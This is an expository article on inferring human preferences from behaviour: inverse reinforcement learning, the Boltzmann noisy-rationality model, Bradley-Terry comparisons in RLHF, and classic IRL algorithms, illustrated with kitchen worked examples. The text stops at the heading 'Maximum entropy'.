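# Inferring what people want from what they do: cooperative preference learning and the assumption of approximate rationality

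## Reading preferences from behaviour: the problem and its origins

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. People do this constantly. Someone who sees a friend break two eggs into a bowl and go to the cupboard for flour might get out the syrup, because she is probably making pancakes. Economists, control engineers, psychologists and AI researchers have each formalised this kind of inference. AI researchers also want machines to do it, so that a robot or software assistant can help people who have never written down what they want.

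To guess what the friend wants, the helper needs three things. The first is a set of possible aims, such as pancakes or an omelette, with a rough idea of how likely each is at this hour in this house. The second is a view of how aims lead to actions, for example that people usually reach for the flour when they want pancakes but not when they want an omelette. The third is a rule for revising how likely each aim is after seeing an action. The second causes most of the difficulty. If the friend is absent-minded, or is only moving the flour out of her way, the helper can see everything correctly and still guess wrong.

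### The vocabulary, with a small example

The standard formal description of someone acting over time is the Markov decision process, which Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard had developed by 1960. It consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the person got there.

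In the kitchen, the starting state is "eggs in the bowl". Every action takes a minute. Pancakes take three actions (fetch flour, mix, fry) and so does an omelette (fetch cheese, whisk, fry). The reward function represents the person's preferences by giving each situation or action a number for how much she wants it. Suppose the friend wants pancakes, so finished pancakes are worth 10, an omelette is worth 0, and each minute of work is worth −1. If she wanted an omelette, the 10 and the 0 would swap and everything else would stay the same.

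A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "With eggs in the bowl, fetch flour with probability 0.8 and cheese with probability 0.2" is one line of a policy. The action value, written Q, is the total future reward the person can expect after taking an action and then acting by a given policy. For the friend who wants pancakes, fetching flour and then finishing the job has a value of 10 − 3 = 7. Fetching cheese has a value of 6 if she then notices and turns back for the flour, since she has lost only a minute. It has a value of −3 if she carries on and ends up with an omelette. In general:

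Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

Here s and a are the present state and action, r is the reward function, p the transition rule and π the policy. The sums average over the states that may come next (s′) and the actions the person may take there (a′). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; it is 1 in the kitchen example.

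The planner is the process that turns a person's reward function into a policy, whether well or badly. A perfect planner would send the friend to the flour every time, because 7 is more than 6. A planner that produces the 0.8 and 0.2 above sends the friend there most of the time. An observer never sees the planner, so they have to assume how a person acts given what the person wants. This assumption is called the human model.

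The same scheme covers quite different activities. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, apply it to golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the ball's position, and an action is a choice of club and shot. Each stroke costs 1, and the transition rule represents the uncertainty about where the ball will land.

What remains is the rule for updating belief, and nearly all of this work uses Bayes' rule:

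P(aim | action) = P(action | aim) · P(aim) / P(action)

Suppose the helper initially gives pancakes a probability of 40% and an omelette 60%, and assumes that people fetch the ingredient they need with probability 0.8. The friend fetches flour. Pancakes now have a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the omelette 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the probability of pancakes rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. The same observation leads to different conclusions if the helper makes a different assumption about the friend. A helper who assumes she is so distracted that she fetches the right ingredient only 55% of the time arrives at about 45%, and still considers the omelette more likely. A helper who assumes she never makes a mistake arrives at 100%.

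Some actions don't change the odds between a person's possible goals, whichever model of human behaviour the observer uses. In a restaurant example from Baker and colleagues, a chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs could be making a frittata or a soufflé. The chef is about equally likely to send for the eggs in either case, so the observer has to wait for the next step.

### Where the idea came from

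Economists were the first to study this problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became the theory of revealed preference, which holds that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. The theory does not require access to her thoughts, but it does require her choices to be consistent. If she chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, with the same prices and budget, the theory cannot assign her a preference between them.

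Probabilistic theories of choice allowed for shoppers like that. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce treated choices as random but assumed that the odds of picking tea over coffee stay the same whatever else is on the shelf. The economist Daniel McFadden turned probabilistic choice into a practical statistical method in 1973. In his account, a person picks the option with the highest utility, but the observer cannot see part of that utility, so the choice looks random.

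McFadden's models dealt with single choices. John Rust extended them to sequences of choices in 1987, in a study of Harold Zurcher, who maintained the engines of a city bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher had to weigh the price of replacing an engine now against the later upkeep and breakdowns of keeping an old one. Rust used the replacement records to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions sensible. This approach, dynamic discrete choice, assumes that the person chooses perfectly and that the apparent randomness comes from what the observer misses, such as an odd noise in one engine.

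Control theorists came to the problem by studying machines. A control engineer normally starts with a cost and derives a controller that minimises it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman started with the controller and asked which cost, if any, it minimises, and he answered the question for linear systems with quadratic costs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and AI literatures, follows this work forward to studies around 2010 that applied it to human movement, including how people plan arm reaches.

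Russell (1998) gave the problem its present name in AI, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a good policy for a given reward function, whereas IRL looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem a full mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them, two of which need the person's entire policy as input. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

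Ng and Russell had two uses for IRL in mind. One was scientific, to find out what a natural system, such as a foraging bee, is optimising. The other was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert. Owain Evans, who has worked on IRL, and a co-author noted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that Russell in particular had later proposed a third use, as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

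Rawat and Rust (the same Rust who studied Zurcher) describe the origins of dynamic discrete choice in economics and IRL in AI as independent, with IRL arriving more than a decade later. That seems right about the methods but a little too strong about the people, since the reference list of *Learning agents for uncertain environments* includes a 1978 paper by the economist Thomas Sargent on firms' demand for labour and a manuscript by Rust himself on whether people behave according to Bellman's theory. The two fields reached the same formula for imperfect choice, the Boltzmann or softmax formula, by different routes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) noted the coincidence and called for more exchange between the fields, and Rawat and Rust repeated that call eight years later.

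Cognitive scientists asked whether people themselves work out what others think and want by assuming that they plan sensibly, and called the proposed mechanism inverse planning. In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a dot, introduced as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway through, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended partly on routes the alien had not taken. When it walked around a wall with a gap in it, they rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, but they did not lower that rating when it took the same path around a solid wall.

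The researchers modelled the alien as an approximately rational planner and inferred its goal by Bayes' rule. The best version of the model, which allowed the goal to change along the way, correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' ratings, while a version with one fixed goal correlated at 0.82. However, a crude rule with no planning ("the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards") reached 0.96. The planning model's small advantage came mostly from a few trials in which the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. Viewers used the earlier path, which the crude rule ignores. In a second experiment, 16 people judged what the alien's goal had been at earlier moments, and the difference was somewhat larger, at 0.95 against 0.91.

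This is reasonable evidence that people assume approximate rationality when they interpret others, at least in mazes. But a machine that learns from human behaviour needs the people it watches to actually be approximately rational, and good agreement among observers is not evidence of that.

### Watching from outside and sharing the task

The helper could be looking into the kitchen through the window or standing at the counter, and the two positions require different methods.

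Through the window, the friend's actions are simply data. Rust was in this position with Zurcher's records, and so were Ng and Russell with their expert. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of also belongs here: in 2024 a team working on Google Maps inferred how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and reported route recommendations that were 16–24% better on its measure of quality. The travellers were not driving for the benefit of the software. (Once they follow its recommendations, of course, the next batch of trips partly reflects the software's own advice.)

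At the counter, the helper's actions change what the friend does. If the helper hands her the flour, she may make pancakes because the flour is there, so the pancakes are weaker evidence that she wanted them in the first place. She may also wait for help, or hold up an empty milk carton to show the helper it is empty, which she would have no reason to do if she were alone. The helper can also act to learn what she wants, for instance by holding out the flour and the cheese and seeing which she takes. Researchers usually model this setting as an assistance game, a two-player game with a shared reward that only the human knows at the start.

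Mistakes also have different consequences. If an observer at the window guesses wrong, someone can check the description before anyone relies on it. A helper at the counter acts on the wrong guess straight away. The friend then has to respond to an omelette she did not ask for, and her response becomes the helper's next piece of evidence.

### Copying behaviour and learning what it is for

A machine could copy what a person does without inferring what they want. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict a person's next action from recorded behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that an advantage of this method is that it doesn't need to assume the recorded actions were good. Given enough recordings of a friend making breakfast, a machine trained this way will reach for the flour where the friend does.

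The clone can fail when something changes. If she moves the flour to another shelf, it may well keep reaching for the old one, whereas a machine that has learned that she wants pancakes can plan a new route. Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, but one trained on a reward function inferred from the same kind of demonstration found a way to crawl.

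Economists want to know preferences, and not just patterns of behaviour, for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past behaviour shows almost nothing about what Danes would do under a lower tax. A 2022 study estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate alternatives. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Denmark has not tested this prediction. Todd and Wolpin offered a better test of this approach in 2006. They estimated a model of preferences using only the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treated group changed its behaviour.

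These successes depend on inferring the right reward function. Rawat and Rust warn that if a self-driving car's reward function conflates what drivers want with city traffic patterns, the car could fail on country roads, much as one trained to copy drivers' actions would.

Inferring what a person wants should also allow a machine to do better than the person. If the friend burns the second pancake every morning, a clone will learn to burn it too. A machine that has inferred her reward function could avoid burning it, provided it can tell that she burns the pancake by accident and not because she likes it dark. This requires an assumption about how often, and in what way, she fails to do what she means to do.

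## The noisy-rationality model of human choice

Most work on preference inference uses a human model in which people usually do what is best for them but make mistakes, and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. Researchers call it noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for how molecules spread over energy levels has the same form. A person in state s takes action a with probability

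P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

The numerator grows exponentially with the action's value, Q. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every action b the person can take, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value.

A person choosing between two options worth 2 and 1 picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0. At β = 1 the options have weights e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so she picks the better one with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. At β = 5 the probability is 99.3%, and it approaches 100% as β goes to infinity. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse option.

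At a given β, the probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the values. For the friend who wants pancakes, fetching flour is worth 7 and fetching cheese is worth 6 if she then turns back, so at β = 1 she also goes to the flour 73% of the time. At this β, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better option, a gap of 2 gives 7.4 to 1 and a gap of 3 gives 20 to 1. The model therefore differs from one in which she fetches the right ingredient 80% of the time whatever is at stake. The observer learns little if she makes an odd choice between two nearly equal options, but has good reason to think she wants something else if the same choice would have left her much worse off.

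The first work on IRL assumed that people choose perfectly, but the field soon moved to the noisy model, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

### Why an exponential

One derivation starts from McFadden's account of choice, in which the observer cannot see part of a person's utility. It assumes that the person acts on the value of each option plus some noise, and that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve, so the person chooses the better of two options with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap)), where the gap is the difference between their values. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, and the result extends to any number of them. A wider spread of noise means a smaller β. Normally distributed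 noise would give almost the same curve for two options but no simple formula for more, so the Gumbel is partly a convenience. The more serious assumption is that the noise is independent across options and has the same spread for each.

In McFadden's model, the noise is part of what the person wants. If the friend reaches for the cheese, perhaps she wanted some this morning, and a good helper should pass it to her. AI researchers usually treat the noise as error, in which case a good helper should pass her the flour. Both interpretations use the same formula, so it can't be used to tell which helper is right.

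A second derivation uses Herbert Simon's idea, from the 1950s, that people look for a good enough option rather than the best one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) represents such a person by ε, the average amount by which her reward falls short of the best. Many patterns of choice fit a given ε. If the options are worth 2, 1 and 0 and she averages 1.5, she might split her choices evenly between the top two, or pick the best three times in four and the worst otherwise. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, so as to assume nothing extra. Here it gives probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, which is the Boltzmann formula with β ≈ 0.83. Every ε corresponds to one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

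Jeon and colleagues conclude that choosing an option that is good enough is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality. That seems too strong. Someone who accepts anything above a threshold is indifferent between the options that clear it, whereas the formula with a positive β always gives the better of two options a higher probability. The derivation does show what an observer should assume if all they know about a person is her average shortfall.

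Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start instead from the cost of thinking. In their account a person begins with habits, a probability p₀(a) of taking each action before she considers the case in front of her. Departing from habit takes effort, in proportion to the information she has to process. She therefore chooses the probabilities p that maximise

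Σ_a p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ_a p(a) · log(p(a) / p₀(a))

where U(a) is the utility of an action. The first term is her average utility and the second is the cost of thinking. The solution makes p(a) proportional to p₀(a) · exp(βU(a)). When all the habits are equally strong, p₀ cancels and the ordinary formula remains, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) also notes.

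Suppose a person with no habits chooses between options worth 2 and 1, with β = 1. Choosing at random gives her an average of 1.5 and requires no thinking. Always choosing the better option gives her 2, but subtracting 0.69 for the thinking required leaves 1.31. She does best by choosing the better option 73% of the time, which gives her an average of 1.73, or 1.62 after subtracting 0.11 for thinking. On this account, her mistakes are sensible because avoiding them would take more thinking than it is worth.

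Habits can change the probability of a choice a good deal. If the friend reaches for the cheese nine mornings in ten out of habit, at β = 1 she will fetch the flour only 23% of the time, even though it is worth 1 more to her. An observer using the ordinary formula, which has no term for habit, would conclude that she prefers omelettes.

One objection to this derivation is that working out the ideal amount of thought is harder than the original choice. Ortega and Braun reply that the person doesn't have to work it out. She can consider options at random until her time runs out and take the best so far. β then corresponds to the number of options she considers. They prove that the two descriptions converge as this number grows. But both also converge on always picking the best option, so the proof offers least support where people consider few options and make many mistakes.

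None of these derivations is evidence that people actually choose this way. Ortega and Braun report that models with randomness generally describe human choices better than models without it, though that is a weak test. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) points to the formula's use in studies of betting, attention to adverts and decisions in the brain. Much of the formula's appeal is practical. It is easy to compute, and it gives every action some probability, so a single slip never rules out the person's true reward function.

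### Noise on each action or on the whole plan

Making breakfast takes several actions. A modeller can add noise to each one, or only once, to the choice of a whole plan.

With noise on each action, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The modeller must also choose which Q to use, because the value of an action depends on what the person does next. Cundy and Filan distinguish two versions. In the first, the person values each action as if she will act perfectly afterwards. Fetching cheese is then worth 6 to the friend, since she would certainly turn back. In the second, she allows for her own later mistakes. If she is very distracted, with β = 0.1, she would turn back only 71% of the time once she has the cheese. Fetching it is then worth only 3.4, so she takes more care over the first step and goes to the flour 59% of the time, against 52% in the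 first version. These figures ignore any other mistakes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes another version, which adds a bonus for randomness and so makes actions that keep more options open slightly more valuable.

When the noise applies to the whole plan, the person in effect picks one trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. The probability of trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(β · r(ξ)), where r(ξ) is its total reward. Gleave and Toyer prove that when the outcome of every action is certain, this formula and the version with the randomness bonus give the same probabilities.

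The two can differ greatly when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from the thesis of Brian Ziebart, who introduced the maximum-entropy approach to IRL. A traveller can take a slow, safe route to a goal or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a bad state otherwise. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100. The shortcut is then worth −49.5 on average, so with noise on each action and β = 1 the traveller almost never takes it. The natural way to extend the trajectory formula is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events. The safe route then has a weight of e, the shortcut that reaches the goal e/2, and the shortcut that reaches the bad state almost nothing. Under this formula, a third of travellers take the shortcut, and almost all of them reach the goal.

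The trajectory formula treats the outcome of a gamble as something the traveller can choose. An observer relying on it would see nothing strange in someone taking the shortcut, and would miss the natural inference that this person doesn't mind the bad state. Ghosal and colleagues apply noise to each action instead, because nobody can choose a trajectory in advance when part of it depends on chance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, still presents the trajectory formula and includes the environment's randomness in the distribution.

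### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

People also reveal what they want without doing a task themselves, such as when they push a robot's arm aside, say which of two results they prefer, or switch the machine off. Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula can cover all of these, and call this approach reward-rational choice. The modeller specifies the options the person was choosing from and the machine behaviour that each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β · reward of that behaviour), using the average reward if the option could stand for several behaviours.

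| What the person does | Options she is choosing from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have followed | That trajectory |
| Compares two trajectories | The two she sees | The one she picks |
| Pushes a robot arm off its path | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the machine off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
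| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction she could have given | Any trajectory that fits the words |

Suppose a kitchen robot is about to carry out a plan and the friend can press a button to stop it. Stopping is worth 0 to her. At β = 1, she stops a plan worth −3 with probability 95% and a plan worth 2 with probability 12%. If she presses the button, the robot should therefore multiply its odds that the plan is the bad one rather than the good one by about eight. If she doesn't, it should multiply the odds that the plan is the good one by about 19.

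The formula covers so much partly because the modeller chooses the options. Ghosal and colleagues also model stopping, but in their version the person sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the best moment to end it, so there are as many options as moments. The same button press then carries different information. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the set of options in a demonstration or a push, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong reward function. For example, if the friend has forgotten that the robot has a stop button, the robot can't infer what she thinks of its plan from the fact that she didn't press it.

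### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It is also the usual model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. Labellers see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward function that makes the recorded picks as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce answers with high reward. Ghosal and colleagues point out that influential work of this kind leaves β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

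The model ties the strength of a preference to how often people express it. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap in reward is 1. Gaps add up, so if they also prefer B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

Under this model, labellers who make mistakes can be more informative than perfect ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the answers, while one who errs more often on close calls also reveals how far apart they are. But this extra information comes entirely from the assumed curve, so if labellers make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how far apart the answers are, the inferred distances will be wrong even when the order is right. The survey cites a 2024 study in which people favoured assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to check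 without help. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would treat assertiveness as something people want.

### The scale of reward

β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product. Options worth 2 and 1 with β = 1 therefore produce the same choice probabilities as options worth 200 and 100 with β = 0.01. A person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly looks the same as one who cares little and chooses carefully. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which is about inferring the rewards of competing players, has the same problem. Multiplying the reward parameters and the noise level by the same number does not change the predicted behaviour, so no amount of data can separate the scale of the rewards from the noise level.

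This often does no harm, because a machine that plans for one person needs only the relative sizes of her rewards, so the modeller can set β to 1 and let the reward function absorb the scale. It causes problems when the machine combines evidence of different quality. The friend might be very reliable when she compares two breakfasts and very unreliable when she steers a robot arm with a joystick, and a machine that uses one β for both will give too much weight to the joystick data. The same problem arises when the machine learns from several people. If one labeller prefers A 73% of the time and another prefers it 95% of the time, the second may be three times as consistent, or may care three times as much. Their choices can show which explanation is right only if the two are known to have the same preferences.

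One way to measure β is to tell people what to want. Ghosal and colleagues gave seven people reward functions for moving around a grid, and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons from each person for each of five such functions. The controls for the demonstrations were slippery on purpose. The researchers used four of the functions to estimate each person's β for demonstrations and for comparisons, and then inferred the fifth from behaviour alone. The estimated β gave better results than the default of 1 for demonstrations. For comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, it made little difference. (A wrong β can badly distort the inferred preferences, as a later section describes.)

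Ghosal and colleagues tested their method on only seven people in a grid task, and they acknowledge that it assumes an experimenter can get someone to adopt a given reward function. According to the RLHF survey, such calibration is infeasible for most tasks. People may also choose more carefully for themselves than in a made-up task, in which case the β from the calibration task would be wrong for their real choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead gives each comparison its own β according to how reliable the answer is likely to be, so that doubtful answers count for less. This still requires a person or system to judge which answers are doubtful.

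### Duplicate options

A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking the red bus, so she does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. She should still drive about half the time, but the noisy-rationality formula now gives each option a probability of one third, so it predicts that she will take a bus two days in three.

The cause is Luce's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the commuter was equally likely to choose the car and the red bus, the two must remain equally likely when the blue bus arrives. (The Boltzmann model satisfies this principle, although Cundy and Filan describe it as violating it.) In terms of random utility, the formula gives each bus independent noise, although whatever puts the commuter off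 one bus today will put her off the other.

This problem is common in robotics, because an arm or a vehicle can follow a continuum of paths, each with countless near-copies. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good paths, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. Adding two more paths on the right, similar to the first, cuts the predicted probability of going left from 50% to 25%. The prediction also depends on how the modeller divides up the decision. If the model assumes that the person first chooses a side, and values each side by its best path, it predicts that she goes left half the time, however many similar paths there are on the right.

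The formula also distorts inference. If someone demonstrates a path that has many near-copies, the formula spreads the probability over all of them, and the robot learns too little from the demonstration. It learns too much from a path with few near-copies.

The repair that Bobu and colleagues propose, called LESS, divides the weight of each path by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / (total similarity of ξ to all the available paths)

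Three near-identical paths then share roughly the weight of one. In a test of this, 77 people chose routes around an obstacle on a screen. Among those who saw one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Of a separate group of 37 who saw three good routes on the right, 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann formula predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but 37 people are too few to rule out that extra routes draw some people to the right.

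LESS requires the modeller to decide in advance which features make two paths similar, which adds an assumption about how the person sees her options. The results with a real robot arm were also mixed. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths to see how much the conclusions varied. In two of three tasks, LESS was generally more consistent than the Boltzmann formula when the robot learned from one person's demonstration. LESS was less consistent when the robot pooled the demonstrations of 12 people.

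### Mistakes with a common cause

The formula with noise on each action multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as if the person made a fresh random draw each time. Jeon and colleagues also multiply probabilities when they combine separate pieces of feedback, and they explicitly assume that each piece is independent of the others given the reward function.

People often repeat a mistake because its cause persists. Suppose the friend wants pancakes three mornings in a row, but someone has swapped the labels on the tins and she opens the cheese each time. A helper who thinks she picks the right ingredient 80% of the time multiplies the odds on an omelette by 4 every morning. Starting from a 60% chance of an omelette, the helper is 99% sure after three mornings. But because the three mistakes have one cause, together they provide about as much evidence as a single mistake, which would justify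 only 86%. Watching her for longer makes the helper more overconfident, because every further morning with the wrong labels multiplies the odds by 4 again.

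## Working back from actions to a reward function

Suppose the friend is standing between the kettle and the coffee machine, and the helper thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. A step towards the drink she wants is worth 2 to her, and a step away from it is worth 1. At β = 1, she steps towards the drink she wants 73% of the time and towards the other 27% of the time, as with the earlier pair of options worth 2 and 1.

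She steps towards the kettle. Tea now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.73 and coffee 0.5 × 0.27, so the probability of tea rises to 73%. If she takes another step the same way, and the helper treats it as a new choice, the odds on tea rise from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1, or 88%. A third step would raise the probability to 95%. A step back towards the coffee machine would cancel the effect of one step towards the kettle.

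This case is easy because the helper has only two reward functions to compare and already knows what each step is worth under both. A robot that learns to cook or drive has to consider infinitely many possible reward functions. To find what an action is worth under each one, it has to work out everything that might follow. The main IRL algorithms differ in how they search through the reward functions and in how much of this planning they do.

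### Constraints on the reward function

The algorithms that Ng and Russell published in 2000 start from the transition rule and the person's policy, which they assume is optimal. If it is, then in every state the action she takes is worth at least as much as any alternative:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Once the policy is fixed, Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where each state's weight is her expected discounted number of visits to it. Each comparison is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under such inequalities, can then be used to search for rewards that satisfy all of them.

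A reward of 0 everywhere is consistent with anything a person does, because every action is then worth 0 and no alternative is better than the one they chose. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy, and deals with it by choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from worse ones. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two further adjustments: a cap on the size of each reward, since the separation could otherwise grow without limit, and a penalty that favours reward functions with few non-zero entries.

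The answer can depend heavily on these adjustments. Suppose the friend always goes to the kettle, and write t and c for the rewards of tea and coffee. The behaviour shows only that t ≥ c. With a cap of 10 and a penalty of strength λ, the program maximises

(t − c) − λ · (|t| + |c|)

Given the same behaviour, it returns t = 10 and c = −10 at λ = 0.9, which would mean the friend loves tea and loathes coffee. At λ = 1.1 it returns 0 for both.

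The constraints also assume that she never makes mistakes. If she goes to the coffee machine once from the same spot, then c ≥ t must also hold, which implies that she is indifferent.

Recent work loosens these constraints. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from several people who share a reward function but differ in skill. Their method takes a declared upper limit ε on how far each person's average reward falls short of the best possible, and keeps every reward function under which all the people stay within their limits.

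Suppose the rewards of tea and coffee, t and c, sum to 1, and one person makes tea 80% of the time with a declared limit of 0.1 on her shortfall. Her shortfall is 0.2 × (t − c) if tea is the better drink and 0.8 × (c − t) if coffee is, so t must be between about 0.44 and 0.75. Adding a second person, who always makes tea and has a limit of 0.02, narrows the range to between 0.49 and 0.75, and adding more people can narrow it further but never widen it.

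Kim and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives in grid worlds and in fine-tuning a language model. They also prove that two common competitors, one based on maximum entropy and one on rankings, can keep a fixed error on data that make the new method's error bound arbitrarily small. But the guarantees depend on the declared limits. If someone sets a limit too low, the method can discard the true reward function. A uniform reward also remains in the set, much as it did in 2000, and Kim and colleagues need extra rules to avoid choosing it.

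### Matching what the expert accumulates

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed only to perform about as well as the expert, without necessarily recovering her reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, where the weights are the reward parameters θ. For a driver, the features might be speed, lane changes and near misses.

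The total reward of a policy is then θ multiplied by its feature counts, which are the average amounts of each feature it accumulates, discounted over time. If a machine averages the same number of lane changes and near misses per trip as the expert, it earns the same reward, however much she minds either one. If the counts nearly match, so do the rewards, because the difference in reward can't exceed the length of θ times the distance between the two sets of counts.

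The algorithm needs the expert's recorded trajectories, the list of features and a way to plan for any given weights. It then runs a loop:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Plan the best policy for those weights, and work out its feature counts.
4. Stop if the margin has become small. Otherwise go back to step 2.

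*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes step 2 as building a classifier that distinguishes the expert's policy from every policy tried so far, and step 3 as searching for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng show that the loop ends after a small number of rounds, with performance close to the expert's under her own unknown reward function.

The output is a policy, or a mixture of the policies tried along the way, and the last set of weights may not reflect what the expert cares about. The policy is also matched to the expert only on the chosen features. If an expert always drives at 50 km/h and the only feature is speed, a machine that drives at 40 on half its trips and 60 on the other half counts as a perfect match because its average speed is the same.

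### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tea-and-coffee update to all possible reward functions. The input is a prior (a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour), the transition rule, a value of β and a list of observed states and actions. The person may make mistakes, and the list need not cover every state. Their formula is

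P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) · exp(β · Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R))

where R is a reward function and Q* is the value of an action if the person acts perfectly afterwards.

This formula drops the denominators of the Boltzmann formula, which is only valid if they are the same for every reward function. They are the same for tea and coffee, where both equal e² + e¹, but not in general. Adding 10 to the reward of every state doesn't change how attractive the actions are relative to each other, but it raises every Q* and therefore the score, so a working program should keep the denominators.

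The modeller can put outside knowledge into the prior. If most situations don't matter to the person, the prior can be concentrated near zero. For a task with a clear goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest one under which most rewards are low and a few are high. They also prove that the 2000 algorithm is a special case of their method, because given a complete and optimal policy, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior concentrated near zero.

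The output is a distribution over reward functions, and a machine has to act on it. A plan's value is a weighted sum of the rewards of states, so averaging its value over all the reward functions gives the same result as computing its value under the average reward function. A machine that will learn nothing more should therefore plan for the average reward function. Suppose the helper thinks there is a 73% chance that the person wants tea rather than coffee. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and making both is worth 8 either way because of the mess. On average, tea is worth 7.3, coffee 2.7 and both 8, so the helper should make both. If it planned only for the most probable reward function, it would make only tea.

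Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning slightly before it reached the best policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the method came closer to the true rewards than the 2000 algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. The comparison is a little unfair to the older algorithm, which assumes a perfect demonstrator. The tests also don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes, since the demonstrators were programs.

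### Maximum entropy

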